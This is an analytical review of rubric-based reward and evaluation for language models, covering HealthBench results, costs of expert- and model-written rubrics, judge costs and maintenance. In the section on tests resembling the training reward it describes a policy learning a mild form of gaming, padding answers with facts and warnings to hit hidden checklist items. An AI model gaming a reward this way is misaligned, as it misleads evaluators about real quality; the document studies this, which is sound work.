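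The HealthBench result is weaker evidence than the mathematics result. The five generic criteria suit algebra problems, but if the medical run used the same wording, its judge had to grade medical answers on how they handled variable constraints. The test also used only 500 HealthBench conversations, and each policy was trained once. Li and colleagues report an interval of about 1.1 points either side of their HealthBench scores. If they used all 5,000 conversations, the interval for 500 would be about 3.6 points either side, which is more than the 2.7-point gap between the two policies. Both policies answered the same questions, so the uncertainty about the gap is probably smaller, but it's still large.

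### Reviewing papers and planning research

Two experiments on scientific work support different conclusions. In *ACTREVIEW*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base to review research papers by identifying a weakness and suggesting how to fix it. The model first learned to imitate example reviews built from real exchanges between reviewers and authors. GPT-5.4 then graded its answers during further training, using either no rubric, a fixed rubric for the task, or a rubric written for the specific weakness in that paper. GPT-5.4 also scored the test.

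| Training | Finding weaknesses | Suggesting fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 59.4 | 62.8 |
| Then fixed rubric | 60.7 | 61.0 |
| Then judge without a rubric | 65.1 | 68.7 |
| Then prompt-specific rubric | 69.3 | 73.4 |

Training with the fixed rubric barely improved the policy and worked less well than training with no rubric. This is surprising, because Li and colleagues found a global rubric better than none on six of seven benchmarks. After imitating thousands of well-formed reviews, the policy may already have met most of the general requirements, leaving little room for its rubric score to rise. A judge without a rubric could still notice that one review made a sharper point than another.

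The prompt-specific rubrics had advantages besides specificity. GPT-5.4 wrote them after seeing sample answers from the policy, so it could aim the criteria at points where those answers differed or went wrong. The rubrics also had hard requirements, and an answer that broke one got zero. Ma and colleagues don't separate the effects of these features from the effect of specificity. A fixed rubric based on the policy's common mistakes might have done better than the one they tried.

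Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, found that specific criteria alone gave no advantage. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write plans for machine learning research, using goals that a language model had extracted from published papers. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model judged the plans. Each goal had its own ten criteria, and seven general guidelines applied to every plan. The guidelines covered, for example, whether the plan was detailed, well justified, free of overlooked flaws and reasonable in cost.

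Claude Sonnet 4 then scored the trained models. The untrained model satisfied 12.0% of the criteria. Training with only the general guidelines raised this to 20.9%, and training with only the goal-specific criteria raised it to 19.8%. The gap between those two results is within the margin of error. Training with both raised the score to 29.7%, or to 23.3% when the researchers added a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Using both therefore improved the score by between 2.4 and 8.8 points over the guidelines alone, depending on whether the single-rubric runs had that penalty.

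The general guidelines did surprisingly well, given that the test used goal-specific criteria. This may be because one of the guidelines requires the plan to handle all the criteria. Many requirements, such as full automation or a limit on cost, are already in the research goal, where a judge can read them without a separate list. In the example that Goel and colleagues print, about half of the ten criteria repeat requirements in the goal. The standard set-up also gave the judge a reference solution, which would supply some of the rest. The global rubric for the students' exam code was also used with a model solution.

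### Why do the results on HealthBench conflict?

On HealthBench, models trained with the global rubric scored 4.5 points higher than those trained with prompt-specific rubrics in the experiment by Li and colleagues, but 2.7 points lower in the one by Wang and colleagues. They also scored lower in the experiment by Gunjal and colleagues. The teams ran the benchmark differently, so the scores aren't comparable across experiments, but the direction of the gap should be.

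Li and colleagues suggest that prompt-specific rubrics help most when requirements vary a lot between prompts, and that broad criteria can be enough elsewhere. This fits IFEval but not HealthBench, where most criteria apply to a single conversation. It also can't explain the conflict, since all three teams tested on HealthBench. However, their training prompts differed. Only about 14% of the questions in the *ARES* data were medical, while Wang and colleagues trained only on medical questions for this test. A model trained on few medical questions might gain more from general habits than from facts about particular illnesses, but none of these experiments tested that.

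The source of the rubrics is a better explanation, and the only one with direct evidence. Wang and colleagues changed who or what produced the rubrics while keeping the policy, judge and medical questions the same. The HealthBench score changed by 2.4 to 3.3 points, about as much as it did between prompt-specific and generic criteria. In a two-by-two comparison by Gunjal and colleagues, writing the rubric with a reference answer had an effect of similar size, 3.9 points.

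The run that rewarded resemblance to a reference answer scored 50.13 on HealthBench, almost nine points above the run with prompt-specific rubrics, although the same model had written the answers and the rubrics from the same documents. Some of the useful material in the documents therefore seems to have been lost when the model turned it into criteria. Gunjal and colleagues found the opposite order, with rubrics beating direct comparison by 35.9% to 31.7%, so the loss isn't inevitable.

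One rubric printed by Li and colleagues suggests what might have gone missing. It gives 10 points for identifying the herpes virus HSV-1 and 8 for naming environmental triggers, and deducts 10 for omitting the difference between the amino acids arginine and lysine. These are all facts from a document, whereas HealthBench also gives points for asking about missing details, sending people to emergency care and using words the person will understand. A good reference answer can show some of these qualities even if nobody lists them, and a global criterion such as clarity can cover some of them too.

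The two global rubrics weren't equally strong baselines. Accuracy, completeness and clarity are sensible criteria for medical advice, but the five that Wang and colleagues name are much less so. A global rubric written by their physicians might have narrowed the gap.

The judge's effect is harder to assess. When grading existing answers, weak judges gained the most from prompt-specific rubrics. *ARES* used the older and probably weaker judge, which should have helped those rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues trained policies with four judges and compared prompt-specific rubrics with no rubric. The rubrics added 4.7 points with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, 0.1 with a 14-billion one, 0.8 with a 32-billion one and 2.6 with GPT-4o-mini. The choice of judge clearly matters, but the gains didn't consistently rise or fall with judge size, and none of these runs used a global rubric.

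The base model can't fully explain the difference in results. A global rubric could plausibly help an untrained model most, by teaching it to stay relevant and organize an answer, while a model like Qwen3-8B already does this and would have more to learn from specific criteria. But Gunjal and colleagues also started from an untrained base model, and their global rubric did worse than prompt-specific ones. No experiment here varies the base model while comparing the two kinds of rubric.

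### Tests that resemble the training reward

HealthBench scores answers mostly with prompt-specific criteria, so it may favor policies trained on such criteria. A policy trained on thousands of checklists may learn a mild form of gaming, in which it mentions many specific facts, warnings and follow-up steps because a hidden checklist is likely to contain some of them.

The risk differs between the experiments. In the two-by-two comparison, Gunjal and colleagues trained and tested on prompts from the same benchmark. Wang and colleagues based their rubrics on a medical list that covers recognizing emergencies, asking for missing context, handling uncertainty and working with health data, which closely matches HealthBench's themes. Their rubrics therefore trained the policy on much of what the test scored, while the five generic criteria did not, although the physicians may have chosen those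 headings simply because they matter in medicine. Ma and colleagues acknowledge a related problem in their experiment, where GPT-5.4 wrote the rubrics, gave the rewards and scored the results.

This resemblance doesn't guarantee a win, as the HealthBench loss in *ARES* shows. It also doesn't fully explain the advantage, because prompt-specific rubrics do at least as well as generic ones on tests that involve no rubric. On the mathematics benchmarks, which check only the final answer, the edited rubrics of Wang and colleagues beat the generic criteria by 1.2 to 3.3 points. Li and colleagues found gains of 0 to 1.3 points on the four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming, all within the margin of error, and a gain of 9.2 points on IFEval.

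But rubrics are mainly for questions that have no final answer to check, and on those the evidence still comes from language models scoring answers. A blind comparison of the two policies' answers by experts would be more convincing. In a study by Goel and colleagues, 25 experts preferred the trained model's research plans to the untrained model's about 70% of the time, but that comparison did not include a model trained on a different rubric.

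## What does each kind of rubric cost to write, run and maintain?

Prompt-specific rubrics cost far more when experts write them than when a language model does. At rates from one clinical study, 20,000 rubrics would cost about $590,000 from clinicians and about $400 from a model. Both prompt-specific and global rubrics also cost money each time the judge grades an answer, and the amount depends mostly on how many criteria there are and how the judge reads them. Maintenance is the hardest cost to estimate because there are no measurements of it.

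### A simple cost model

The cost of prompt-specific rubrics grows with the number of prompts:

**prompt-specific cost = number of prompts × (writing + review per prompt) + revisions to every affected rubric**

The cost of a global rubric doesn't:

**global cost = one drafting and calibration effort + revisions made once**

Calibration means trying the criteria on sample answers and adjusting the wording until the judge applies them as the experts intended. It costs about the same whether the rubric covers a hundred prompts or a million. Both formulas leave out the cost of running the judge, which depends on how many answers it grades.

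### Rubrics written by experts

The best cost figures come from *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested Hyperscribe, a tool that turns recordings of medical visits into updates to the patient's chart. For each of 823 cases, clinicians compared three to five notes from the tool, picked the best and the worst, and wrote a rubric, typically with five criteria. The judge then used the rubric to grade both notes three times, and the researchers accepted the rubric only if the best note's lowest score was above the worst note's highest score.

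Twenty clinicians spent 919 hours over five months producing 3,108 accepted rubrics. That is 17.7 minutes per rubric, or about $29.50 at $100 an hour.

The $29.50 figure is probably too low for planning purposes. Clinicians created 5,797 rubrics, of which only a little over half passed the test, and the study used only 1,646, two for each case. One reviewer complained of having to find "a distinction without meaningful difference" between the best and worst notes. Dividing the cost of the same hours by the 1,646 rubrics used gives about $56 each. However, the 919 hours include reading the cases, ranking the notes and reviewing the scores, and a team that only wanted rubrics could skip some of that.

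Legal rubrics cost more. *LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of open-ended questions on Chinese law. Three legal experts worked in turn on each question's reference answer and rubric, and each earned between $44.10 and $73.50 per question. The total for 872 questions was about $154,000, or $177 per question. The midpoint of the pay range gives almost exactly the same total, so the total may be an estimate rather than a sum of actual payments.

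The researchers had three Qwen models of very different sizes answer each question, and flagged rubrics that failed to score the stronger models higher. An AI tool proposed repairs, which legal experts checked. The researchers then dropped questions whose rubrics still couldn't separate the models. The final benchmark has 649 questions, which raises the cost to about $237 per question kept.

The legal rubrics are also much longer, with 19 criteria on average. The legal project paid about $12 per criterion in the final set, and the clinical one about $11. This comparison is rough because the legal figure includes reference answers and the clinical one uses a median length. But it suggests that length explains much of the price difference, and that a rubric of seven or eight criteria might cost $80 to $100 if experts write it and weak rubrics are thrown out.

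Review can take as much effort as writing. For *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) recruited 182 professionals in law and finance, who wrote 1,100 tasks with 19,356 criteria, or about six tasks per person. For each task, a professional wrote a question based on real practice, sometimes as a conversation of up to ten turns, and then 10 to 30 weighted criteria. A second expert reviewed and edited the result, and an automated check looked for criteria that were vague or tested more than one thing. Staff also checked a random sample by hand.

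At the end, independent experts judged 93.9% of the criteria they reviewed to be valid. If that rate holds for the whole benchmark, experts would still dispute about 1,200 criteria. A team with a global list of ten criteria could put all ten through the same process in a day or two.

### Rubrics written by a model

Shah and colleagues also had OpenAI's o3 write one rubric for each of their 823 cases, which cost about $14, or just under $0.02 per rubric. The figure is partly an estimate, because they assumed that o3's hidden reasoning used five times as many tokens (the chunks of text that models are billed for) as its visible output.

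Gathering the material a model needs to write a rubric can cost more than writing the rubric. In *RubiCap* (Huang, Salekin and colleagues, 2026), the task was to describe images in detail. For each of 50,000 images, five models wrote captions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro compared these with the policy's own caption and turned that caption's shortcomings into criteria. The captions from the two commercial models cost $517 and writing the rubrics cost $111, a total of about 1.3 cents per image, excluding the cost of running the three open models.

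The table applies these rates to a training set of 20,000 prompts, about the size of the medical set that Gunjal and colleagues used.

| Who writes the rubrics | Cost per prompt | Cost for 20,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, counting all accepted rubrics | $29.50 | $590,000 |
| Clinicians, counting only rubrics in use | $56 | $1.1 million |
| Legal experts, with reference answers | $177 | $3.5 million |
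| o3 | $0.02 | $400 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with captions | $0.013 | $250 |

Even at the lowest expert rate, the work would take 5,900 hours, or about three years for one full-time clinician. This is why researchers who train models on tens of thousands of prompts nearly always have a model write the rubrics, and why expert-written rubrics appear mostly in benchmarks.

The clinicians' and o3's prices aren't directly comparable, though, because Shah and colleagues tested every clinician's rubric against its author's ranking of the notes but applied o3's rubrics without such a test. If a clinician spent three minutes checking each model-written rubric, that would add $5 per rubric, or $100,000 for the whole set, compared with $400 for writing them. Checking a random sample of 1,000 would cost $5,000. The budget therefore depends largely on whether unchecked rubrics are good enough.

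None of these studies gives a price for a global rubric. As a generous guess, ten experts might each spend a 40-hour week drafting and calibrating one, which would cost $40,000 at $100 an hour. The same money would buy about 1,400 prompt-specific rubrics at the clinicians' lower rate, or two million from o3. By this estimate, a carefully made global rubric costs much less than 20,000 expert-written prompt-specific ones, but a hundred times as much as 20,000 unchecked model-written ones. The usual argument that global rubrics save money on writing holds only if people write or check the prompt-specific ones.

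Unlike a prompt-specific rubric, a global rubric can grade a new prompt immediately. Grading a million live conversations a day with prompt-specific rubrics would cost about $20,000 a day at o3's rate, and each conversation would have to wait for its rubric. A fixed benchmark can reuse its rubrics because its prompts stay the same. Shah and colleagues graded 57,610 notes from seven versions of Hyperscribe, with ten notes per case for each version. Averaged over those notes, the clinicians' time cost about $1.60 per note, and grading an eighth version would need no more of their time.

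### What the judge costs

In training, the judge has to grade every answer the policy writes. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) counted an average of 7.52 criteria per rubric in a sample of 1,500 of the science rubrics from Gunjal and colleagues. If the policy writes 16 answers to a prompt and the judge checks each criterion in a separate call, the prompt needs about 16 × 7.5 = 120 calls each time it comes up in training.

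| Rubric | One call per criterion | One call per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-specific, 7.5 criteria | 120 | 16 |
| Global, 4 criteria | 64 | 16 |
| Global, 20 criteria | 320 | 16 |

The four-criterion global rubric needs fewer calls only because it is short. A long global rubric needs more calls than a typical prompt-specific one. If the judge reads the whole rubric at once, all three rubrics need the same number of calls.

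Making fewer calls saves less money than the table suggests. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had three inexpensive models grade the same answers both one criterion at a time and with all the criteria together. Checking one criterion at a time took 4.9 times as many requests, but cost much less than 4.9 times as much.

| Judge | One criterion at a time | Whole rubric at once | Cost ratio |
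|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.84 | $1.01 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $20.59 | $11.52 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $4.18 | $3.40 | 1.2 |

Most of the money was spent on the text the judges wrote, including their reasoning, and they had to reason about every criterion whether they checked the criteria separately or together. For two of the judges, the providers also discounted text that many requests shared, such as the standard instructions at the start. The discount didn't cover the answer being graded, because each request put the criterion before it. Putting the answer first would probably have made separate checks cheaper still.

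Judging all the criteria together can save much more when the judge writes little. In *MatrixReward* (2026), the judge compared every pair in a group of eight answers, which makes 28 pairs. Judging all the criteria for a pair in one call, instead of one criterion per call, cut the calls per group from 112 to 28. Token use fell by 74%, almost as much as the number of calls, and the trained model's average score on four benchmarks fell from 63.02 to 62.23. The number of pairs grows quickly with group size. A group of 16 answers has 120 pairs, so an average of 7.5 criteria would take 900 separate checks.

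In tests by Rao and Callison-Burch, judges were no less accurate overall when they read the whole rubric at once. Only four of 27 comparisons showed a clear difference, two in favor of each method. This supports RAND's advice to give the judge the whole rubric by default.

These prices also give a rough idea of what grading would cost during training. Grading 16 answers to each of 20,000 prompts, one criterion at a time, takes 2.4 million calls. At the experiment's average cost per call, that would be about $900 with Luna and $9,900 with Gemini, though the actual cost depends on the length of the answers. Either way, one pass through the prompts could cost more than having a model write all the rubrics. A four-criterion global rubric would roughly halve the grading cost.

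Changing the judge can save far more than that. Rao and Callison-Burch also tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each permitted verdict instead of writing text. It graded the same material for about 6 cents and was clearly less accurate than the language models in only 4 of 27 comparisons. Xie and colleagues trained a small classifier to read verdicts from the internal activity of a 1.7-billion-parameter model. In otherwise identical training runs, judging took 2.33 hours with the classifier and 24.98 hours with an 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its verdicts. The policy trained with the classifier also scored higher, at 0.643 against 0.594.

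The whole training run was only about a fifth shorter, because the judge's calls ran in parallel and the other steps still took time. Training the classifier also required 3,766 verdicts by GPT-4o, which cost about $2.43. When Xie and colleagues trained such a classifier on science rubrics and applied it to medical ones, its agreement with GPT-4o was 0.718, compared with 0.782 for one trained on medical rubrics. A global rubric should suit this approach well, because the classifier would apply the same few criteria every time, but neither study tested that.

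### Keeping rubrics up to date

None of these studies reports what it cost to keep a rubric up to date. Chen and colleagues' survey describes RubricsTree, a project in which a physician-led panel keeps revising its criteria as clinical understanding improves, but it gives no figure for the panel's time. The discussion below therefore uses invented numbers to reason about how the costs should behave.

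Prompt-specific rubrics are hardest to maintain when a medical guideline changes. Suppose doctors changed the recommended first dose of sodium bicarbonate for severe acidosis. The team would have to update the dose criterion in the earlier worked example, the reference answer behind it, and every other rubric that depends on the old advice. A global rubric that only requires the answer to be correct wouldn't need new wording, but a judge model trained on the old guideline might mark the right dose as wrong. Editing the criterion wouldn't fix that, so the team would have to switch to a newer judge or give the current one the text of the new guideline.

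Facts that vary by place cause a similar problem on a smaller scale. *PRBench* covers 114 countries and dependencies, and some of its criteria cite specific sections of law. If one country amends its tax code, only a few rubrics need to change, but someone has to follow the law in all those places to know when.

Policy changes are much easier to handle with a global rubric. If a company decides that its assistant should stop adding a disclaimer to every medical answer, it can delete or reverse one global criterion. With prompt-specific rubrics, the same preference may appear in thousands of places in slightly different words, and any that the team misses will keep rewarding the disclaimer. In the HealthBench sample graded by Agnoli and colleagues, each shared criterion appeared about 180 times on average. Keeping one master copy of each shared criterion would let a team update every instance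 at once, but this wouldn't work for criteria written separately for each prompt.

Any such revision starts with finding the affected rubrics. Searching for "bicarbonate" would catch most of them, but would miss a criterion that only mentions "correcting the acidosis gradually". The affected rubrics are easier to find if each criterion is labelled with its topic and country and linked to the guideline it came from. If the criteria have no labels, a model can read every rubric and flag those that the change might affect. At the prices above, screening 20,000 rubrics would cost about $7 to $80.

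Correcting them would cost more. If the change affected 2% of the rubrics and a clinician spent five minutes on each, the 400 corrections would take 33 hours and cost about $3,300. A model could rewrite all 400 for $8, but it might also change criteria that were fine and undo experts' earlier corrections.

The tests that researchers use on new rubrics can help find outdated criteria, but they can also miss them. Shah and colleagues' test checks that a rubric still ranks the best note above the worst, so an outdated rubric will pass if the best note contains the same outdated advice. The *LEXRUBRIC* test compares stronger and weaker models, so it could reveal an outdated criterion if the stronger models have learned the new rule and lose points for applying it.

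Rubrics can also become less useful when nothing in medicine or law has changed. As Hyperscribe improved, its median score rose from 84% to about 95%, and in the last three versions at least a quarter of the scores were 100%. Many criteria were therefore at or near saturation, and distinguishing the next versions would require harder ones. Replacing all 1,646 rubrics at $56 each would cost about $92,000 again. A global rubric saturates too, but there is only one list to replace.

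A mistake in a global criterion does more damage than one in a single prompt-specific rubric, though people are more likely to notice it. But the same mistake can appear in many prompt-specific rubrics. If the model that writes them has the wrong dose for a drug, it may put that dose into every rubric about the drug, and each rubric will look reasonable on its own. Checking a random sample can easily miss such an error, because a drug that appears in 20 of 20,000 prompts would turn up only once, on average, in a sample of 1,000.

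Scores from before and after a rubric correction aren't comparable, so the team has to regrade the affected answers. Correcting 400 prompt-specific rubrics means regrading only the answers to those 400 prompts, but editing a global criterion means regrading every answer, at least on that criterion. If a policy has already trained on the faulty rubric, correcting the rubric doesn't undo what the policy learned, so the team may also have to pay for more training.

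## Can a language model write the prompt-specific rubrics?

At least when given a good reference answer, a language model can write prompt-specific rubrics that train a policy about as well as physicians' rubrics do. Rubrics written from the question alone are weaker. Their scores often match experts' judgments of which existing answers are better, but revising an answer to satisfy them may not raise its score on an expert's rubric.

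A rubric costs about two cents to write, so quality matters more than price when choosing a method. The main methods differ in what the model sees besides the question when it writes the rubric.

### Starting from a reference answer or a document

Gunjal and colleagues gave the rubric-writing model a question and its reference answer, and asked it for criteria that a judge could check without any other information. They told the model that the reference answer was ideal but not exhaustive, so it could add criteria of its own.

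Their HealthBench training experiment, described earlier, also included a policy trained on physicians' rubrics and one that simply imitated expert answers.

| What the policy learned from | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers, no rubric | 20.4% |
| Model-written rubrics, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics, with reference answer | 35.9% |

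The model-written rubrics' 1.1-point lead over the physicians' is probably noise, so it's safest to call the result a tie. In a separate set of runs, rubrics from the same model (OpenAI's o3-mini), also written with reference answers, gave 37.2%. What looks like the same method therefore produced results more than 1.1 points apart. A tie is still surprising, because the test itself uses physicians' rubrics and theirs might have been expected to come first.

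When the models had no reference answers, the result depended somewhat on which model wrote the rubrics. Rubrics from GPT-4o gave 34.2%, close to the physicians' result, while those from five other models gave between 31.1% and 32.7%. All six models are now old, and a newer one might need the reference answer less.

Many prompts have no reference answer, so in *ARES*, Li and colleagues had a model write the question, answer and rubric from a source document. The documents were web pages and PDFs from collections used to pretrain language models. Gemini 3.1 Pro discarded those that were too vague or opinionated to support a clear question. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the rest with a subject and up to three kinds of reader, so that one medical article could lead to a question from a student and another from a family caregiver. Gemini then wrote the question, answer and rubric in a single pass,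 with 4 to 6 criteria for a simple question and up to 15 for a complex one.

Claude checked the results. Each question had to make sense without the document and not give away its answer. Each answer had to be faithful to the document, and each rubric had to have valid weights and include negative criteria. The pipeline kept about 72% of its material.

These checks compare the answer with the document, so they can miss errors in the document itself. The first filter screens documents for accuracy, but it relies on Gemini's existing knowledge. None of the checks tests whether the rubric scores a good answer above a bad one. That may partly explain why training with these rubrics produced a worse policy on HealthBench than training with a short global list.

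### Starting from other answers or other rubrics

A reference answer shows what a good answer contains, but not how answers usually go wrong. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed the rubric-writing model a better and a worse answer to the same prompt and asked for criteria that explain the difference. Some criteria are hard rules stated in the prompt, and the others are principles, such as staying focused.

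One of their prompts calls for a vivid character description in fewer than two paragraphs. Two other judge models preferred a longer answer that broke the limit. The judge with a rubric, which listed the limit as a hard rule, chose the answer that followed it.

Liu and colleagues also have the model judge the same answers using each rubric it wrote, and they discard the rubric if it leads to the wrong choice. This is a fairly weak test when there is only one pair of answers. A rubric would pass half the time if the judge guessed at random, and even a useless rubric would pass if the judge could already recognize the better answer.

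With the surviving rubrics, Liu and colleagues trained one 8-billion-parameter model to write rubrics from the prompt alone and another to judge with them. Across a range of tests that involve picking the preferred answer, the pair averaged 70.1%, compared with 57.7% for the same base model without this training. Since they trained both models, the gain doesn't show how much the rubrics improved.

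In a more informative comparison, they found that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite averaged 64.9% when it judged without a rubric and 71.3% with rubrics from GPT-4.1 mini, which had no special training in writing them. So a capable model can write helpful rubrics from simple instructions, at least for everyday requests.

For each new question, Dhole's method, RubricRAG, uses a search model to find the 20 most similar questions in a collection that already has expert-written rubrics. Those questions and their rubrics go into the prompt as examples, and Qwen3-14B writes a rubric for the new question. Dhole tested RubricRAG on 300 HealthBench questions, along with a version that used 20 random examples and a zero-shot version with instructions but no examples.

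| | Zero-shot | Random examples | Similar examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to physicians' criteria (0 to 1) | 0.521 | 0.548 | 0.567 |
| Rank correlation with scores from physicians' rubrics | 0.426 | 0.466 | 0.545 |
| Average score for physicians' answers | −0.035 | 0.397 | 0.408 |

Retrieval improved every measure, though the rubrics were still far from matching the physicians'. The share of physicians' criteria with no close counterpart in the model's rubric fell from 56% to 41%, and the share of the model's criteria with no counterpart in the physicians' rubric fell from 56% to 42%. Dhole calls the model's unmatched criteria hallucinations, but some may be sensible points that the physicians left out.

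The zero-shot rubrics have a negative average score in the last row, while the physicians' own rubrics gave the same answers an average of 0.366. This suggests that something is wrong with the zero-shot rubrics. Dhole describes them as generic, but the one printed in the paper, for the woman in labor at a rural health post, also has its penalties backwards. All five of its negative criteria describe good behavior. For example, it gives −4 points to an answer that "does not downplay the urgency" and −5 to one that avoids suggesting home treatment without professional care.

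The five positive criteria add up to 17 points and the five penalties to −17, so an answer that meets all ten criteria scores 0. To get full marks, an answer would have to earn all the positive points and make all five mistakes. The instructions may have caused this, because they describe negative criteria as things a response "must avoid", which could lead the model to start criteria with "avoids". Examples show the model how the points work, which may be why even random ones brought the average close to the physicians' figure.

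In the rubric written with similar examples, only one of the five penalties is backwards. But the rubric counts the emergency transfer twice, giving 10 points for advising it and deducting 10 for failing to stress it. An answer that omits the transfer scores 20 points lower, in a rubric whose positive points total 57. This kind of repetition became more common with retrieval.

Similarity to expert criteria is also a poor goal in itself. Dhole used GRPO to train a rubric writer, with a reward based mostly on similarity to the physicians' rubrics. Similarity rose from 0.521 to 0.551, but the correlation between the scores given by the generated rubrics and those given by the physicians' rubrics fell from 0.426 to 0.331.

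### Do they rank answers as clinicians' rubrics do?

In the study of the note-taking tool Hyperscribe, each case had rubrics from two clinicians and one from o3. Shah and colleagues used Kendall's tau to compare how these rubrics ranked the same ten notes. Tau is 1 if two rubrics put the notes in the same order and 0 if they agree no more than chance.

For the first four versions of the tool, the two clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other more than with o3's. For the last three, they agreed more with o3's (tau of 0.42 to 0.46) than with each other (0.38 to 0.43). Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.42 means that two rubrics order about 71% of pairs the same way.

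By then many notes had nearly perfect scores, so small differences decided the ranking, and two careful clinicians can easily disagree about those. Shah and colleagues call this ceiling compression, and they attribute the result partly to it and partly to an improvement in o3's rubrics. The result therefore doesn't mean that o3 had become as good as a clinician at writing rubrics.

Some of the agreement also came from the study's design. Every rubric had to include one criterion on completeness and one on not repeating the patient's chart, and the clinicians' rubrics had a median of only five criteria. So two of a clinician's five criteria usually covered the same subjects as two of o3's, although the same was true between clinicians. The results do support using o3's rubrics alongside the clinicians' to grade notes. They also show that experts disagree a good deal, so a model's rubric can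 differ from one expert's without being wrong.

Scores from o3's rubrics were nearly as repeatable as scores from the clinicians' rubrics. When the judge graded the same note twice, the two scores differed by a median of 0.75 percentage points with o3's rubrics and zero with the clinicians'. This suggests that a judge can apply a model-written rubric consistently, but not that the rubric's criteria are right, since the judge would apply a wrong criterion just as consistently.

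### What happens when the answer changes to suit the rubric?

All these comparisons use answers that already exist. In training, the policy changes its answers to earn a higher score, and a rubric that grades existing answers well may be a poor guide to improving them. Skalnes and colleagues designed a test for this, called interventional transfer, and ran it on 105 HealthBench questions:

1. GPT-5.6 Terra answers a question.
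2. Another model writes a rubric from the question alone.
3. Terra edits its answer to meet every criterion in that rubric, changing as little as possible.
4. A judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, grades both versions with the physicians' rubric.

They measured the improvement as a share of what was left to gain:

**transfer = (expert criteria met after the edit − expert criteria met before) ÷ (expert criteria not met before)**

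Suppose the physicians' rubric has 12 criteria and the first answer meets 8. If the edited answer meets 9, the transfer is 1/4, or 25%. If the edited answer meets one new criterion but no longer meets one of the original 8, the transfer is zero.

The three rubric writers differed only slightly on the usual measures. Their rubrics overlapped moderately with the physicians' and gave moderately correlated scores. But when Terra edited its answers to satisfy rubrics from Qwen3.8-27B, a small open model, the answers did no better on the physicians' rubrics. With rubrics from Claude Opus 5, the transfer to the physicians' rubrics was 11%. With rubrics from DeepSeek V4 Flash, it was between the two and not clearly different from zero.

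The generated rubrics were much better at detecting when answers got worse. When Terra edited its answers to fail a generated rubric, the answers also failed 55% to 70% of the physicians' criteria they had previously met. When it edited them to fail the physicians' rubric, they failed 40% to 65% of the generated criteria they had previously met. A company could therefore use a model-written rubric to detect that an update has made its assistant worse, even if the rubric is a poor guide to improving it.

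Part of this contrast may come from how much text was deleted. The answers edited to fail a generated rubric shrank to 42% of their original length on average, and deleting more than half of an answer will lower its score on almost any rubric. But the contrast remained when Terra edited for one criterion at a time, which shortened the answers by only about 8%. Adding something to meet a generated criterion did not improve the result on any expert criterion in 82% to 87% of cases, while removing something to fail a generated criterion left the physicians' verdicts unchanged in only 47% to 57%.

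### Why correlation can mislead

Two rubrics with few criteria in common can still agree on existing answers, because those answers differ in overall quality and stronger models tend to score higher on both. Training on one rubric can raise a model's score on that rubric without improving anything that appears only in the other.

The rural labor question makes this concrete, using invented scores. Suppose the expert and generated rubrics have eight criteria each, all with equal weight.

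| Answer | Generated rubric | Expert rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2/8 | 2/8 |
| Average | 4/8 | 4/8 |
| Strong | 6/8 | 6/8 |
| Strong, edited to pass the generated rubric | 8/8 | 6/8 |

The correlation is perfect on the first three answers. The strong answer recommends a transfer and lists the danger signs, which both rubrics reward. It misses the expert criteria on explaining what to do about a prolapsed umbilical cord and about heavy bleeding after the birth. It also misses two generated criteria, admitting uncertainty and mentioning a birth plan. Adding a sentence on each of these two would earn full marks from the generated rubric, but the answer still wouldn't tell the woman what to do if she bleeds heavily.

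The results suggest that something similar happened with Terra's answers. The generated criteria that its first answers already met had an average similarity to the physicians' criteria of about 4.5 on Dhole's scale from 0 to 9, compared with 3.5 for the criteria they missed. Most rubric writers would include the central points of a medical question, and a strong model already covers those. The points it misses tend to be ones on which rubric writers differ.

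This may also be why the result doesn't contradict the training experiments. Gunjal and colleagues trained a small base model that probably missed many central points, so it could learn a lot even from rubrics written without a reference answer. GPT-5.6 Terra had much less to learn from them. If this is right, generated rubrics should help most early in training and less as the model improves, but none of these studies tested this.

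There are other reasons to be cautious about the low transfer. Skalnes and colleagues edited answers but didn't train a policy, and training can change general habits that a minimal edit doesn't. The rubric writers had no reference answers or examples, so the study didn't test rubrics made with them. Results also depended on which model wrote the answers, and the contrast between improvement and damage was missing for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.20.

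The experiment also had no second physician's rubric for comparison. Shah and colleagues' clinicians agreed only moderately about clinical notes, so an answer edited to satisfy one physician might not gain much on another's rubric. Opus 5's 11% would look good if the transfer between physicians' rubrics were 15%, but poor if it were 60%.

### What is lost without an expert?

Experts know about mistakes that are hard to guess from the question. The physicians' rubric for the woman in labor deducts 10 points for telling her to try to rotate the baby's shoulders, which she can't do herself, and another 10 for suggesting steam from boiled eucalyptus or neem if she develops a fever. The zero-shot rubric has only general warnings, such as one against interventions that need equipment the health post doesn't have. Rotating the baby's shoulders needs no equipment, so that warning doesn't cover it.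 Comparing a better and a worse answer can reveal unusual mistakes, but only if the worse answer contains them.

Useful negative criteria seem especially hard for models to write. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the Pitfall criteria, which describe common mistakes, the trained policy's score stayed at 37.2%. They suspect that the model couldn't predict which mistakes the policy would make. A criterion about a mistake the policy never makes is saturated from the start. *ARES* requires negative criteria, which make up about 26% of its total, but this doesn't ensure that they are relevant. Showing the model that writes the rubric some of the policy's answers, as Ma and colleagues did for paper reviews, is more promising.

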